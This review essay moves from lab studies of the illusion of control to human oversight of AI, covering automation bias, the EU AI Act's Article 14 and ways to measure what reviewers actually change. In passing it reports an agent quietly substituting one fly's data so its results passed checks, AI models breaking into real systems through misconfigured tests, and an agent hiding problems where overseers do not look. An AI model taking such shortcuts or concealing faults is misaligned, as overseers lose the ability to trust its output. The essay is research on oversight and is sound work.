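The camp experiment was small, and its volunteers already liked technology. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* adds the objection that the training and the test were too similar for anyone to be sure the lesson would transfer.

*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* addresses most of this. After a pilot with 287 students, instructors taught the workshop during ordinary lessons to 1,668 students in 40 Spanish schools, using a metal ring in place of the bar. Of the students who tried the ring, 90% said it worked at least a little. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes because pandemic rules kept classes apart. The comparison classes first attended a workshop on astronomy and space travel, then did the drug task, and only afterwards learned about fair comparisons.

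The published statistics imply that, in a random pair of one trained and one untrained student, the trained student gave the useless drug the lower rating about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. For the effective drug the figure was about 51%, close to the 50% expected if training had no effect. So the training made students doubt the useless drug but hardly changed their opinion of the effective one. The analysis treated classmates as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is, but an effect this large in so many schools is unlikely to come from a few unusual classes.

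Six months later, 257 trained students from ten of the schools and 96 students from the same schools who had never taken part did a new task. They played scientists who injected evil aliens to test whether the injections caused a mutation that made the aliens harmless. About half of the original effect remained. When a trained student was compared with an untrained one, the trained student gave the lower rating about 63% of the time for a useless injection and 54% of the time for an effective one. The difference between these figures was only just reliable, so the evidence that the training improved judgment, rather than making students more doubtful in general, is weaker at six months than on the day of the training.

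The follow-up has another weakness. The trained students had already judged two drugs in the earlier study, and the researchers had explained to them what the task was about, whereas the comparison students were new to it. Some of the lasting benefit may therefore come from familiarity with the task.

The training seems to have had a lasting effect mainly on how students weighed evidence. On the day of the workshop, trained students gave the useless drug to 53% of patients, and the others gave it to 66%. Six months later, trained students gave the useless injection to 60% of patients, and the others gave it to 66%. The trained students had largely gone back to acting too often, but they still rated the injection lower than the others did.

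In all of these tests, the effective treatment multiplied the success rate by six, which even a fairly sceptical person would notice. Nobody has shown that trained students still recognise a weaker treatment, such as one that raises recovery from 60% to 75%, where a mild general scepticism would impair their judgement most.

### Written instructions and payment

*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* tested whether a few minutes of reading could replace a workshop, which takes a trained instructor and more than an hour. Some participants read one paragraph on why clinical trials leave some patients untreated. Others read it and also judged three claims by imaginary drug companies, and learned whether they had judged correctly. Everyone then rated a useless drug on a scale from −100 to 100.

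In the two experiments where participants chose whom to treat (about 500 people in total), the reading lowered ratings by about 7 points. About half of that drop was associated with treating fewer patients, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. In a third experiment, 382 students watched a fixed sequence of patients instead of choosing whom to treat. There, the single paragraph had no detectable effect. The version with practice claims may have helped a little when recoveries were common, but the evidence was inconclusive.

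The reading helped in a different way in the fourth experiment, where 386 participants decided once how many of 40 patients to treat and then saw all the results on a single screen, instead of learning from one patient after another. The reading hardly changed how many they treated, which was already close to half, but the paragraph lowered ratings by about 8 points and the longer version by about 11. People can apply advice about comparing the four counts when they have them in front of them, but apparently find it much harder when they must build up an impression over 40 trials.

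The sizes of the effects don't support the researchers' suggestion that short reminders may work as well as more extensive training. The original workshop lowered ratings by 31 points on a scale half as long, though with teenagers in a classroom instead of adults online. None of the four experiments included a drug that worked, so the small reductions could also reflect caution about drugs in general.

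*Reducing the causal illusion* tested whether paying people for accuracy would improve their judgments by making them try harder, and found no improvement in two experiments. On top of £1 for taking part, some participants could earn a bonus of up to £2, losing 2 pence for every point by which their rating of a useless drug missed the correct answer of zero. They learned about the bonus just before giving their rating in one experiment, and before seeing the first patient in the other. In each experiment, the data were around five or six times as likely if the bonus had no effect as if it had one.

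In a third experiment, the same researchers replaced the money with advice. Participants read that people often misjudge such drugs and that they should compare recoveries with and without treatment. These participants rated the drug less effective, at least when they had a generous budget for buying it, and the lower ratings were associated with treating fewer patients. But they also had a different goal, to find out whether the drug worked rather than to cure as many patients as possible, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the goal. Still, the contrast with the bonus suggests that people who overrate their influence mostly think they are judging correctly and are not being careless, so paying them more gives them no reason to switch methods.

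### Making action costly

Researchers can get people to act less without teaching them anything. Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, asked psychology students to cure as many of 50 emergency patients as they could. The drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Half of the students were told that it would give every patient a severe and permanent rash, and they saw the rash appear whenever they used it. The others were told nothing about side effects.

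Among the 74 students who used the drug at least once, those who saw the rash gave it to about 34 percentage points fewer of their patients and rated its effectiveness about 22 points lower. Once Blanco and colleagues took account of how often each student had used the drug, the rash made no further difference to the ratings. That counts against the idea that students rated the drug lower just because it was unpleasant. It is not conclusive, because students who came to doubt the drug also had a reason to stop using it.

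A tight budget has a similar effect. In the three experiments on payment, some participants had a tight budget that shrank noticeably with each dose, although it was large enough to treat everyone. In all three, they treated fewer patients than participants with a generous budget, and in two they gave reliably lower ratings.

These are large effects for so little effort, but they probably don't make anyone a better judge. A student who gives the drug less often to avoid the rash sees fewer coincidences between treatment and recovery, but nothing suggests that she has learned to compare recovery with and without treatment. Given a harmless remedy next, she will probably use it freely and be misled again. The experiments also didn't include an effective drug. Someone who gives such a drug to only two or three patients because of its side effects has little chance of finding out that it works,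 so side effects may prevent true beliefs as well as false ones.

Acting less can even strengthen the illusion of control. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's actions seemed to cause something unpleasant that they had no influence over. Researchers advised some of them to act less and warned them about other possible causes, and these participants ended up with a stronger illusion. It is unclear whether the advice to act less or the warning was responsible. But acting less is bad advice for someone who believes that sitting in row 13 brings bad luck, because she already avoids the row and can only learn that it is harmless by sitting there more often.

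### Showing people another cause

When people credit their own actions with outcomes that something else caused, showing them the other cause might help. Vadillo, Matute and Blanco (2013), in *Fighting the Illusion of Control*, had 20 students try to stop unpleasant flashes on a screen by moving a joystick, which had no effect. Half of the flashes ended after one second and half after five. For ten of the students, asterisks filled the screen for half a second just before each flash ended. The instructions had said that asterisks would turn the flashes off.

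Students who saw the asterisks rated the influence of their own responses at 34.5 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who did not. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this difference, because when a signal comes before every ending, people attribute the endings partly to the signal and less to the joystick. But with ten students in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The asterisks were also unusually obvious, and natural recovery comes with no such clear signal.

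Merely mentioning other causes seems to do much less. Vadillo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warning people that they might have no control over the flashes did not change their ratings. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* provides stronger evidence, from two experiments with 260 people each. Learning that a useless drug had been given to patients chosen at random did not lower people's ratings of it, even in the second experiment, where they had to show that they understood why random assignment mattered.

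In the first experiment, 88% of participants said that untreated patients had recovered naturally. But when asked why treated patients had recovered, only 24% gave only that reason. Another 58% credited both nature and the drug, and 16% credited the drug alone. Those who gave only the natural explanation rated the drug much lower than the rest did. The workshop teaches people to apply what they know about untreated patients to treated ones, a step most participants missed.

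Competition between causes can also hide real influence. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment that first gave some people a strong false belief in a useless drug and others only a weak one. Everyone then saw patients who took that drug together with one that worked. Those with the stronger belief gave the effective drug less credit. People will give their own actions less credit when they can see another explanation, whether or not the actions deserve it, so showing them another cause improves their judgment only if that cause is the right one.

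## Whether people overseeing AI overrate their influence

*Human oversight* means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. It reduces errors only if their reviews improve what the system does. Overseers may give their own checks too much credit for good results, even though they can see that the system itself produces most of them. Similarly, many participants in the drug experiments credited the drug when treated patients recovered, even though they knew that untreated patients recovered naturally.

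### Why oversight resembles the drug task

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 customers, and 950 of the answers are good. An overseer reads every answer before it goes out. She corrects 10 of the 50 bad ones but spoils 10 good ones. Customers receive 950 good answers, the same number as without her, so the ΔP of reviewing is zero.

The reviews may seem to her to work very well. If she learns how the answers turned out, she will see 950 coincidences, in which she reviewed an answer and it was good. She will also remember the 10 mistakes she caught. She has no unreviewed answers for comparison, just as a participant who gives the drug to every patient has no untreated patients. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the learning rates used earlier, the associative strength of reviewing would settle at about 0.71, and more experience would not lower it.

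An overseer can also go wrong in a way that participants in the drug task cannot, because she often decides for herself what counts as a mistake. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines an AI tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and asks how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose that there are only two possible diagnoses, and that the tool's errors are unrelated to the doctor's. Out of 100 patients, one would expect:

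| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor disagrees with the tool about 26 patients. If she overrides it every time, she corrects 8 errors and introduces 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. At the time, all 26 look to her like errors she caught. Unless she later learns the true diagnoses, she has little reason to change her mind.

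Overseers have some evidence unavailable to participants in the drug task. An overseer who notices that an answer cites a nonexistent law can remove the citation and know that she made a difference, without comparing success rates. But many overseers never learn how a decision turned out, so they have few coincidences between their actions and outcomes to learn from, and their sense of influence must depend more on what they expected when they started.

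The comparison with laboratory experiments also depends on what an overseer thinks of as acting. If she counts each approval as an action, she acts constantly, and good results keep following her actions. If she counts only objections, she acts rarely, and the laboratory findings give less reason to expect a strong illusion of control. Researchers could test this by comparing overseers who must click "approve" with overseers whose silence counts as approval.

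### Automation bias and missing safeguards

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It can occur with or without an inflated sense of influence. Two overseers might both approve every output, including the bad ones, while one knows she is a formality and the other believes she is keeping the public safe. Both show automation bias, but only the second overrates her influence. The doctor who overrides the tool 26 times also overrates her influence, but she relies on the tool too little and wrongly thinks her corrections help.

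People can also be wrong about whether a safeguard is in place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet, and the company's AI models broke into real systems.

Some papers on AI use "illusion of control" more loosely than psychologists do. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* warns that oversight may remain an illusion of control unless people spell out what makes it meaningful. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people set rules in advance for *AI agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks with many steps, and inspect the agents' records afterwards. They raise the illusion of control as an objection to their own proposal, acknowledging that written rules and regular inspections could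 look like control without changing anything. Both papers apply the term to the whole oversight arrangement, and neither argument depends on measuring what overseers believe about their own influence.

### Experiments on overseers

Few studies of AI oversight measure both how much difference overseers make and how much they think they make. The claim that overseers overrate their influence therefore rests largely on analogy with experiments using buttons, light bulbs and imaginary drugs.

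In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) measured how much overseers actually changed the grades they reviewed. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10 and said that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could easily work out the correct grade. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

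The suggested grade was always 3 points from the correct grade. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the correct grade on average, and how much of that 3-point error their review removed.

| Suggested grade | Supposed source | Average error after review | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 points | 54% |
| Too harsh | AI system | 1.58 points | 47% |
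| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.93 points | 36% |
| Too lenient | AI system | 1.81 points | 40% |

Teachers showed automation bias when the grade was too harsh, correcting it less if they thought it came from an AI system. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subjects, regions and backgrounds, the remaining error was 0.3 points (22%) larger. When the grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

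The researchers suggest that teachers accepted harsh grades from the AI system because harshness made it seem competent. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, so the answers may partly be justifications of that grading. Teachers also rated the AI system as less able than the colleague, whether the grade was harsh or lenient.

More strikingly, much of the error remained whatever the source, even though the teachers could count the right answers. A teacher who raises a grade from 5 to 7 when it should be 8 has helped the student, and may believe she has fully corrected the grade. To find out whether teachers overrate their corrections, a researcher would have to ask teachers how much of the error they think they removed and compare their answers with the last column of the table.

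An older experiment found that letting people adjust an algorithm's suggestions made them more confident, although their adjustments made the suggestions worse. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran it in autumn 2021 and summarise it in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. They asked 292 students at a technical university to use short profiles of other people to predict how well those people had done in a maths test. The students could get a suggestion from a statistical model or from a person. The two suggestions for each profile were almost identical, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

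When the students had to accept the model's suggestion unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the suggestion, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust suggestions with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to adjust them by less.

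This would be expected if the students overrated what their adjustments added, but it does not prove that they did. A student may be confident in a prediction because she trusts the model, without thinking that she improved it. It is also reasonable to prefer a model one can adjust if one can recognise its errors, though these students mostly could not. The size of the effect is weak evidence about experts who oversee current AI systems, because the students were using a simple statistical model on an unfamiliar task.

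The experiment that comes closest to comparing believed and actual influence is in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), where 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions, such as landing or flying higher, and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left one, two, four or all six actions available and greyed out the rest. In the first nine emergencies, one of the available actions would save the drone. In the tenth, nothing participants did could prevent a crash.

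Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I could have prevented the drone from crashing." Nobody had any influence over the last crash, but people who had been able to choose among actions felt more responsible for it and saw a stronger causal link between themselves and the crash than people who had only one action available. Having six actions instead of two did not reliably change how responsible they felt.

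Participants with a choice had good reason to believe that some action would have worked, because one always had before. They could also have crashed earlier drones by choosing badly, whereas people who had only the correct action could do so only by failing to take it. When rating the statements about "the drone", some of those with a choice may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they really could have prevented. Their ratings therefore may not show that choice created an illusion of control, an effect that Klusowski and her colleagues had hardly found in lotteries.

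*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) also reports that, among participants in the drone task who had more than one action available, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Feeling free to decide may have helped them, or saving more drones may have made them feel more in charge, much as frequent successes raised the ratings of Jenkins and Ward's participants.

People seem to have some insight into how much they rely on AI advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified samples with the help of biased advice from an AI system. Those who made more errors with this help also said they had followed the advice more (a correlation of 0.49). They also tended to find the advice more helpful (0.43), even though it had misled them more often. The first correlation shows that people who relied heavily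 on the system tended to know that they relied on it more than others did, but all of them could still have underestimated how much they relied on it.

### How a human overseer affects other people's trust

Even if an overseer judges her influence correctly, the people who depend on her may overrate it. In-Mind describes a growing number of studies in which members of the public and people affected by AI decisions feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved. It suggests this can happen even when the human's role is purely symbolic. For instance, a patient may assume that the doctor who signed off an AI diagnosis could explain or change it, when she can do neither.

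However, comfort measures people's beliefs only indirectly. Someone may prefer a human overseer because she wants a person to complain to, without expecting the decisions to be more accurate.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives only indirect evidence that a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions she did not really control, though Baum and colleagues later cited it as showing this. In workshops, the researchers asked 12 experienced graders to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, then discuss the work and design a better interface for it. The workshops show how the graders experienced the task, but to learn whether oversight makes marks seem more legitimate, researchers would have to ask the students who receive them.

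The graders' experience shows how such legitimacy could be undeserved. They had less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, but all four groups concluded that this was not feasible. One grader said that somebody had to be responsible for the grades and that it could not be the AI. A student told that an experienced grader had checked her test might reasonably imagine a more careful review than one person could do in that time.

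### Overseeing AI agents

Checking an AI agent is harder than checking a grade, because the agent may take many steps to reach its result. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them.

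That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's final figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they retraced how the agent had reached its result. Someone who checked only the figures would have approved them, and the approval would have looked like successful oversight. In real research, where nobody knows the correct figures beforehand, the same check could also let through results from an atypical fly.

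Retracing an agent's steps takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find out which two US presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when an agent is nearly always right.

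If the laboratory findings carry over, better systems could widen the gap between how much influence overseers believe they have and how much they actually have. Frequent success would make overseers less watchful, so they would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Meanwhile, the good results that followed their approvals would make them feel more in control. The fieldwork supports only the claim that oversight becomes harder. It does not show how much influence reviewers believe they have, and researchers whose job is to test agents are probably more alert than most users.

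Companies may encourage users to feel in control. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company assured users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt or stop the agent at any point. But the ability to stop an agent gives users influence over it only if they can tell when to stop it.

Professional software developers also rely on signs of success that can mislead them. In interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. If the tests miss a fault, the developer sees the code pass and has no reason to doubt the tests or the result. The interviews also show why counting corrections can understate an overseer's influence. Developers limited what agents could do and planned the work with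 them beforehand, so someone who approves everything at the end may already have changed a great deal.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. Users receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them carefully, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They also lose skills they no longer practise, including those needed to recognise mistakes. If this is right, an overseer's influence can shrink while the number of outputs she approves stays the same. An overseer who judges her influence by how much she reviews would not notice the decline.

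The paper is a review and an argument with no new field data, and some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as help with writing essays. Researchers could test more directly whether overseers' influence declines, and whether they notice the decline, by following the same overseers for months and planting errors for them to find.

### Overseers who think they change nothing

Overseers can also doubt their influence, sometimes with good reason. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that chatted with 159 students in a statistics course. Each week, every tutor reviewed at least five conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it affected students,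 so the feedback changed the assistant only once. In week nine, the researchers used it to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly to make explanations shorter and have hints reveal less of the answer.

In a workshop after six weeks, seven of the eight tutors said they were concerned that the effect of their feedback was unclear. They were right to doubt it, because their feedback had not yet changed the assistant. One of them still called giving feedback on its mistakes "empowering" and "a dopamine hit". Correcting a system can evidently feel effective before it has any effect, although the same tutor recognised that the effect was not immediately visible.

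By the second workshop, after 12 weeks, the tutors had influenced one revision of the assistant. Seven of the eight now reported a greater sense of mastery, but all eight were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. It is hard to say whether they were underrating their influence, since one revision in that time is not much. The greater sense of mastery may have come from several new features that Faas and colleagues introduced along with the revision.

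Doubt may also lead overseers to stop objecting. An overseer who raises no objections cannot find out that somebody would have listened, just as the dogs that no longer tried to jump the barrier could not find out that they could escape. The tutors described their task as tedious and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. This is consistent with a gradual loss of interest, but it does not show that they reviewed less carefully or objected less often.

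The drone experiment suggests that taking away overseers' choices could add to such doubts. People with only one available action found their work less meaningful than those with a choice, and Faas and colleagues report that the difference grew as the task went on. The people with one action seldom rejected it. They were right to accept it in the first nine emergencies, because the simulated AI system made no mistakes. In the tenth, the system offered only an action that would crash the drone, but they had never faced a situation where objecting would have been justified.

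## Designing AI oversight that shows what interventions do

An overseer can learn whether her objections make a difference only by comparing what happens when she objects with what happens when nobody does. In most oversight jobs, somebody would have to arrange that comparison.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person must meet four conditions to oversee an AI system effectively. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. She needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. She also needs *self-control*, which she may lose if she is exhausted or the work is too dull to concentrate on. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, which means she has to want to reduce the risk.

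Overseers can have causal power on paper but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could officially override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in EU institutions (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as another example.

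An overseer also needs to know how much causal power she has and what she achieves with it. Epistemic access gives her part of this, because it includes knowing what an intervention would do in the case in front of her. But she may know that her corrections take effect and not know whether they improve the results overall. The overseer who corrected ten answers and spoiled ten could change any answer she liked, yet the number of correct answers stayed the same. If an overseer overrates her reviews, she has no reason to ask for more time or a second reviewer, and her employer may neglect other safeguards. If she underrates them, she may stop objecting.

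Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Like ΔP, this reduction is a difference between what happens with and without the intervention, so good results under oversight are not enough to show it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

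As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by EU safety rules, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems already in use by the relevant date fall under the article only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

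Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not mention the tendency to rely on that output too little, or to overrate one's own influence. A warning about over-reliance might lead the doctor who overrode a better diagnostic tool 26 times in 100 to override it more often.

Awareness may also do little by itself, since short written advice only slightly weakened the illusion of control in the laboratory. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty of awareness. It also argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

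Regulators will need some way to test whether human oversight complies with the rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. (This is Markus Langer, not Ellen Langer, who ran the lottery experiments.) An auditor with a checklist might ask whether overseers have been trained and told about over-reliance, and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a while and measure whether they notice its errors and correct them properly.

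Checklists are cheap, but an organisation could satisfy every item while its overseers improve nothing. Empirical tests require expertise, may not carry over between workplaces, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. Under either approach, the auditor could also check how well overseers judge their own influence by asking what share of errors they think they catch and comparing their answers with the measured share.

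### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose that an AI system's outputs are right 96% of the time without review and 97% of the time with it. Review then removes a quarter of the errors, which may be well worth its cost. To detect the improvement, an organisation could compare reviewed cases with unreviewed ones. By the usual standards, it would want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the *power* of the test) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of cases needed in each group is about

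7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to 5,300. If review instead raised the success rate from 90% to 96%, about 280 cases in each group would be enough.

A reviewer cannot answer the first question from her impressions, however attentive she is. Even in an exact count of 100 reviewed and 100 unreviewed cases, the reviewed ones would do no better about 42% of the time. In the second example, someone would still have to keep good records, but a few weeks of them might be enough.

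### Five designs and the evidence for them

Organisations could use at least five methods to show overseers what their interventions do. The table separates what researchers have tried with AI systems from what is inferred.

| Design | What it can show | Evidence with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Omit some reviews at random | How much review changes results overall | Tested as an experimental comparison; routine use is an inference |
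| Record reviewers' decisions without applying them | What reviewers would correct and what they would spoil | Tested in part, by having people think before they decide; the rest is an inference |
| Insert cases with known answers | What share of errors reviewers catch | Tested on AI monitors and in experiments with human reviewers |
| Report what overrides changed | Whether overrides help or harm | Inference |
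| Rehearse the stop function | Whether an intervention takes effect, and how fast | Inference |

Every row also relies on the inference that the results would give overseers a more accurate idea of their own influence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks, so even the tested designs may work differently in real jobs.

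### Omitting some reviews

The most direct way to measure the effect of human review is to leave a random selection of cases unreviewed and compare their results with those of the reviewed cases. The unreviewed cases serve the same purpose as the untreated patients in the drug task. A comparison of this kind showed that the students who adjusted a statistical model's predictions made them worse.

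The drawback is that errors reach people. In the first example, leaving 5,300 cases unreviewed would let through about 53 errors that review would have prevented. That may be acceptable for product descriptions but not for medical diagnoses. It may also be illegal in the EU, where data protection law restricts decisions made by machines alone (World Economic Forum, *The oversight paradox*, 2026).

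Organisations that make too many decisions to check them all already review only a sample. EDPS warns that reviewers then discover errors only after decisions have taken effect, and may never notice that a system treats some group badly. It recommends checking more of the cases that are risky or that the system is unsure about. This is sensible for safety, but it makes reviewed and unreviewed cases hard to compare. If reviewers get the hardest cases, those cases may turn out worse than the rest even though review helps, just as a painkiller can look harmful if a patient takes it only on her worst days. The organisation can avoid this by randomly choosing which cases to review among those of similar risk.

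The comparison also measures only the effect of the review that it omits. Passi and Singh count steering an agent as oversight, along with monitoring it as it works and auditing it afterwards. An overseer who has steered an agent well may find little to correct at the end, so omitting only the final review would understate her influence.

### Recording decisions without applying them

For a trial period, reviewers could check cases as usual while the system's original outputs go out unchanged. The organisation would then have two versions of every case, one with the reviewer's changes and one without. Suppose the reviewer would correct 2% of all outputs and spoil 1%, which again raises the success rate from 96% to 97%. Detecting that improvement by comparing the two versions would take about 2,350 cases, instead of 10,600 split between two groups. Someone would have to establish the right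 answer only for the cases the reviewer changed, because the two versions of every other case are identical.

Reviewers may be less careful if they know that their decisions have no effect, and hiding this from them would be deceptive. It is also hard to defend releasing an output that a reviewer has just marked as wrong. Testing reviewers on old cases with known answers avoids the deception and any harm from releasing such outputs, but the reviewers may still be less careful. Sometimes, however, the original decision prevents anyone from learning the right answer. If a bank's AI system rejected a loan applicant, for example, nobody knows whether she would have repaid the loan.

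Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the system's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop the AI's answer from influencing people before they have formed a view. The organisation can then also compare the reviewer's judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision. Sterz and colleagues cite research on AI-supported decisions in which making people think about a case first seemed to partly reduce the AI's influence, but also made people accept the system less. The method takes time because the reviewer must do the whole task herself, which may be impossible for an agent's long projects.

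### Inserting cases with known answers

Software called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of dangerous objects to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the security screener whether she caught each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions.

This method needs far fewer cases. The benefit of review depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many good outputs she spoils:

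gain = error rate × share of errors corrected − success rate × share of good outputs spoiled

Suppose 4% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those but spoils 1% of the good ones. Her net gain in accuracy is 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.96 × 0.01, or about one percentage point. If the organisation tests her with 100 planted errors, the standard error of her catch rate would be 5 percentage points, which changes the estimated gain by only 0.2 points. The test must also include correct outputs, because if she spoils 2% of them instead of 1%, the gain almost disappears while her catch rate stays the same.

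AI companies have begun to use this method to test AI monitors, the systems that check what AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research planted failures in records of real agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed. According to the paper, nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who receive the cases these monitors flag. It proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that neither the monitors nor the reviewers catch.

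That share can be much larger than a reviewer would guess from her own record. Suppose the monitor passes 80% of flaws on to her and she recognises 60% of those. Together they catch only 48% of all flaws, and she never sees the 20% that the monitor missed.

How reliable the results are depends on which errors are planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign. Planting only obvious faults would have encouraged that confidence. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could hide problems there, and ordinary planted errors would then overstate the overseer's influence. They also warn that employers could use the scores to monitor staff, and that people may try to raise their scores instead of improving their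 oversight.

Where planting errors is impractical, two people can review the same cases independently to estimate how many errors they miss. If each finds 20 errors and 10 of these are the same, each has found half of the errors the other found. If they miss errors independently, each has therefore found about half of all the errors, so there are about 40 in total, including about 10 that neither found. But some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the number missed is probably higher.

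### Reporting what overrides changed

Organisations can also tell overseers how their overrides turned out. The doctor who kept overriding her diagnostic tool would learn that most of her overrides had been mistakes.

The number of overrides is much less informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often people override a system with how often it errs, and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not really reviewing it. But matching rates don't prove that someone is really reviewing it, because if a system errs in 4% of its outputs, a reviewer could override a different 4%. EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have rejected exactly the recommendations that were wrong, or rejected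 a few more or less at random. To know which, someone would have to check what happened in the cases where the officers disagreed with the system.

The way an organisation collects this information can change people's behaviour. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must write a report after each override may let an output stand when they can't easily explain their doubts. They also mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel "needed". An organisation could reduce both problems by requiring the same short record for approvals and overrides, and by reporting the results of overrides instead of rewarding their number.

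A report on overrides leaves out errors that the overseer approved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), about companies that use AI to do AI research, proposes recording whether and how people reviewed each output, then tracking any defects found later, how serious they are and how long they took to find. These records would reveal some missed errors, but they would not by themselves show what effect review has, because people may choose riskier outputs to review and may look harder for defects in those outputs afterwards.

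### Rehearsing the stop function

An overseer who has never pressed the stop button could learn from a rehearsal how long the system takes to stop, whether it finishes actions already under way, and whether it leaves anything in a dangerous state. She could also discover obstacles of the kind the Polish advisers faced, such as needing approval from a manager nobody can reach.

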